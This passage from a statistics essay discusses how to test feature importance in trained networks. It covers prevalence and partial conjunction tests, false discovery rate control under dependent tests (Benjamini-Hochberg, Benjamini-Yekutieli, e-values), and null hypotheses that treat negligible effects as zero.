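A significant mean squared slope also reveals little about the slope at typical inputs. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, make a similar point about brain scans. Researchers often test whether a classifier that uses people's brain activity to tell two experimental conditions apart has an average accuracy above 50%. The classifier's true accuracy can't be below chance for any person, so the average is at chance only if accuracy is at chance for everyone. Rejecting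 that null hypothesis shows only that the effect exists in some people.

Squared slopes can't be negative either, so the same reasoning applies to them. Differences in slope between inputs even increase the statistic, because the mean squared slope equals the square of the average slope plus the variance of the slopes.

The function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.28)$ responds to $x$ in only 10% of the population. Its mean squared slope is 0.1, the same as for a feature with a slope of 0.32 everywhere. With enough data, a population test will find both features significant. The median rule, Q-GS with $\lambda = 0.5$, will find only the second significant.

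To detect the first feature, $\lambda$ has to be above 0.9. But at $\lambda = 0.95$, an irrelevant feature whose evidence values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a Q-GS of about 0.05, the usual cutoff. The original ReLU function is a borderline case for the median rule because exactly half of the population has a slope of zero, so the result depends on whether a sample contains more negative or positive inputs.

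Allefeld and colleagues recommend testing how common an effect is instead of its average size. The null hypothesis is that the share of the population with an effect is at most $\gamma$. If $N$ independent tests all have p-values of $p_{\max}$ or less, the p-value for this null hypothesis is at most

$$\bigl[(1 - \gamma)\, p_{\max} + \gamma\bigr]^N .$$

Suppose we run a replacement test on 20 randomly chosen houses, and every p-value is 0.05 or less. We can then reject every $\gamma$ up to 0.85 and conclude that the feature matters for more than 85% of houses. But if one house has a p-value of 0.9, we can't reject $\gamma = 0$. The method can show that an effect is widespread, but it will almost always fail to detect an effect that occurs in 10% of the population. It also requires independent results, so it suits replacement tests of a fixed network better than slopes estimated from one training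 sample.

Partial conjunction tests are better for rarer effects. In *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021), their null hypothesis is that fewer than $u$ of $m$ individual null hypotheses are false. According to *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012), testing $u = 1, 2, \dots$ in order gives a lower confidence bound on the number of false null hypotheses.

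Suppose five houses have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.600. The Bonferroni version multiplies the $u$-th smallest p-value by $m - u + 1$, with $m = 5$, which gives 0.005, 0.016, 0.036 and 0.060 for the first four. The first three are below 0.05, so we can be 95% confident that the feature matters for at least three of the five houses. This holds however the tests depend on each other, but it applies only to these five houses.

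To test features within a sub-population, Gimenez and Zou generate knockoffs from a model of the whole data set and restrict only the importance scores to the sub-population. The FDR guarantee for the sub-population is as strong as the global one. Restricting the data first would leave less data for modelling the features and would require knockoffs for the sub-population's own distribution, which are generally intractable to construct.

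The choice between the mean and the median depends partly on how common an effect must be to count as global, which data can't settle. But we can estimate how common an effect is in a trained network by computing slopes at a random sample of inputs. If 100 of 1,000 inputs have a slope above a chosen size, the share in the population is probably between 8% and 12%. For $f_0$, the most useful evidence would come from simulations in which features have an effect at 1%, 10% or 50% of inputs, and researchers check how often each method's lower bound on that share is correct.

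### A million tests on one network

One of the larger simulations by Liu and colleagues has 10,000 inputs and 100 features, 50 of them irrelevant. Testing every feature at every input takes a million tests, and the null hypothesis is true in 500,000 of them. If the p-values are exact, testing at the 5% level gives 25,000 false positives on average. The median rule does not reveal them because an irrelevant feature can be significant at 5% of inputs and still have a median p-value near 0.5.

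Dependence between the tests doesn't change this average but greatly increases the spread. If the tests were independent, the number of false positives would have a standard deviation of about 154. But results for the same feature all come from the same fitted model. In the extreme case of a linear model, the estimated slope is the same at every input, so each irrelevant feature produces either no false positives or 10,000. The standard deviation is then about 15,400, and there is an 8% chance of no false positives.

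The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's usual bound on the false discovery rate holds only for independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. The bound for arbitrary dependence is about 14.4 times as high for a million tests. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives short proofs of both bounds.

For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also controlled the false discovery rate (FDR) for two-sided tests of correlated Gaussian statistics, which are a reasonable model for tests of estimated slopes. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with an example in which the FDR exceeds 0.0104 at a target of 0.01. The language model GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof, and Dobriban checked it.

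That excess is small, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) shows that the worst-case ratio of the FDR to its target has no upper limit as the target approaches zero. One-sided tests still keep the FDR within its target if every irrelevant feature's statistic has nonnegative correlations with all the others.

Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proves a limit on the damage. For two-sided tests at target $q$, with a share $\pi_0$ of true null hypotheses, the FDR is at most

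$$u\,\bigl(1 + \log(1/u)\bigr), \qquad u = e\,\pi_0\, q ,$$

when $u$ is below 1. This bound holds for any number of tests. At $q = 0.05$ and $\pi_0 = 1$, it is a weak 41%. To guarantee an FDR of 5%, an analyst would have to run the procedure at 0.32%. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction for a million tests requires 0.35%, so Wei's bound allows a less strict level only above about three million tests.

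Another solution is to replace p-values with e-values, which are nonnegative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Wang and Ramdas (2020) prove in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that their e-BH procedure controls the FDR without a correction, however the e-values depend on each other. To report $k$ of $m$ hypotheses at level $\alpha$, the procedure requires each of the $k$ to have an e-value of at least $m/(k\alpha)$.

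The wealth from the betting test x-SKIT is an e-value, so e-BH could use it directly. But x-SKIT stops when the wealth reaches 20 at the 5% level. If every successful test stopped at exactly 20, e-BH would report nothing unless all million tests succeeded. Reporting 100,000 of them requires a wealth of 200 in each, so the analyst would have to bet for longer.

| Procedure, 5% target | Dependence allowed | Requirement for a million tests |
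|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | any | p-value at most 0.00000005 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | none, or certain positive kinds | the usual thresholds |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | any | run Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.35% |
| Wei's bound, two-sided tests | jointly Gaussian statistics for true nulls | run Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.32% |
| e-BH | any | e-values instead of p-values |

All of these except Bonferroni control the average share of false discoveries over data sets, and the share in a single data set can be much higher. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests with 90% true null hypotheses and a target of 10%. With typical correlations of about 0.1, the average share stayed at 9%, but its standard deviation rose from about 1 percentage point to 5.

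Sun attributes the stable average to how the procedure sets its cutoff. When correlated noise makes more irrelevant features look significant, the procedure rejects more hypotheses and its cutoff becomes looser. The relative excess of false positives is smaller at a looser cutoff, which largely offsets the extra errors. Sun assumes weak correlation, but instance-wise tests of the same feature can be almost perfectly correlated.

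Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) show in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* that strong correlation can produce many false discoveries at once. They shuffled the group labels in real biological data sets, so that every finding was false. In data on about 65 metabolites, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reported no findings in about 96% of cases, but in the rest it sometimes reported about 85% of the metabolites. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction made such failures rarer and less severe in their simulations, but it also found fewer real effects. A long list of significant features is therefore not good evidence that at least some of them are real.

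The verdicts also depend on which tests are corrected together for multiple testing. Correcting each loan applicant's list of reasons separately can produce many false lists, though it seems natural because each applicant reads only one. If no feature matters for any of 10,000 applicants, about 500 of them will still get a list at the 5% level, and every item on those lists will be false.

To check whether a correction works for a given network and data set, an analyst could follow Kanduri and colleagues: shuffle the outcome, retrain the network, run all the instance-wise tests, and repeat many times. The largest counts of significant results across repetitions matter as much as the average. This check covers only the case where no feature has an effect, so simulations with a known $f_0$ are still needed for mixtures of relevant and irrelevant features.

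### Exactly zero or too small to matter

Burns and colleagues argue that a null hypothesis of exactly zero is always false for a dense network, and it may rarely be true of the world either. *REACT to NHST* (2023) quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who wrote that the null hypothesis is "always false in the real world" and that a test with a large enough sample will therefore reject it. The house-price data, in which 64 of 68 features were significant, are consistent with this.

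The null hypothesis can instead include effects too small to matter. *PROTEST* (2024) calls this a pragmatic hypothesis and traces the idea to Hodges and Lehmann in 1954. *Nonparametric FBST for Validating Linear Models* builds a threshold for such effects into the Full Bayesian Significance Test (FBST), including for variable selection.

Suppose we treat slopes between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible and the posterior is normal. We call the slope negligible if the central 95% of the posterior lies entirely inside this range, and relevant if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise we leave the question open.

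| Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Evidence for exactly zero | Central 95% | Result with the range ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | < 0.000001 | 0.03 to 0.07 | negligible |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.34 to 0.44 | undecided |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.104 to 0.496 | relevant |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.69 | undecided |

Testing whether the slope is exactly zero gives the same result for the first and third rows, although the slope in the first row is certainly small. The range also distinguishes that small slope from the uncertain one in the second row.

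It is hard to choose the range of differences that count as negligible. *Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019) bases the range on how differences affect prediction. In its example comparing groups' scores on a cognitive test, a difference is negligible if the score would not let a classifier distinguish the groups well. With small samples, the hypothesis test is inconclusive for all three comparisons.

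A bank could do something similar. If its credit score has to move by 0.05 to change a decision, and an applicant's scaled income could realistically change by 0.2, then the income change can't alter the decision as long as the slope stays below 0.25 over that whole distance. A function like $x^2$ has zero slope at $x = 0$ but gets steeper as $x$ moves away, so it's safer to define the range by the largest change in output over a realistic change in the feature than by the slope at one point.

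Liu and colleagues mix the two approaches, because they test for a slope of exactly zero but grade the instance-wise results against a small threshold. A test that correctly detected a nonzero slope just below the threshold would therefore be counted as a false positive.

Exact zero is a sensible null hypothesis when something rules out an effect, as with a column of random numbers added to the data. In other cases, an analyst could estimate the effect from increasingly large samples. Exact zero remains plausible if the estimate keeps shrinking towards zero, but if it levels off at a small positive value, zero is the wrong null hypothesis and the analyst has to decide whether that value matters. The slope of $x_6$ in the simulation is exactly 0.1, so the feature is relevant if only slopes within ±0.05 count as negligible, and negligible if the range is ±0.2, however much data we collect.
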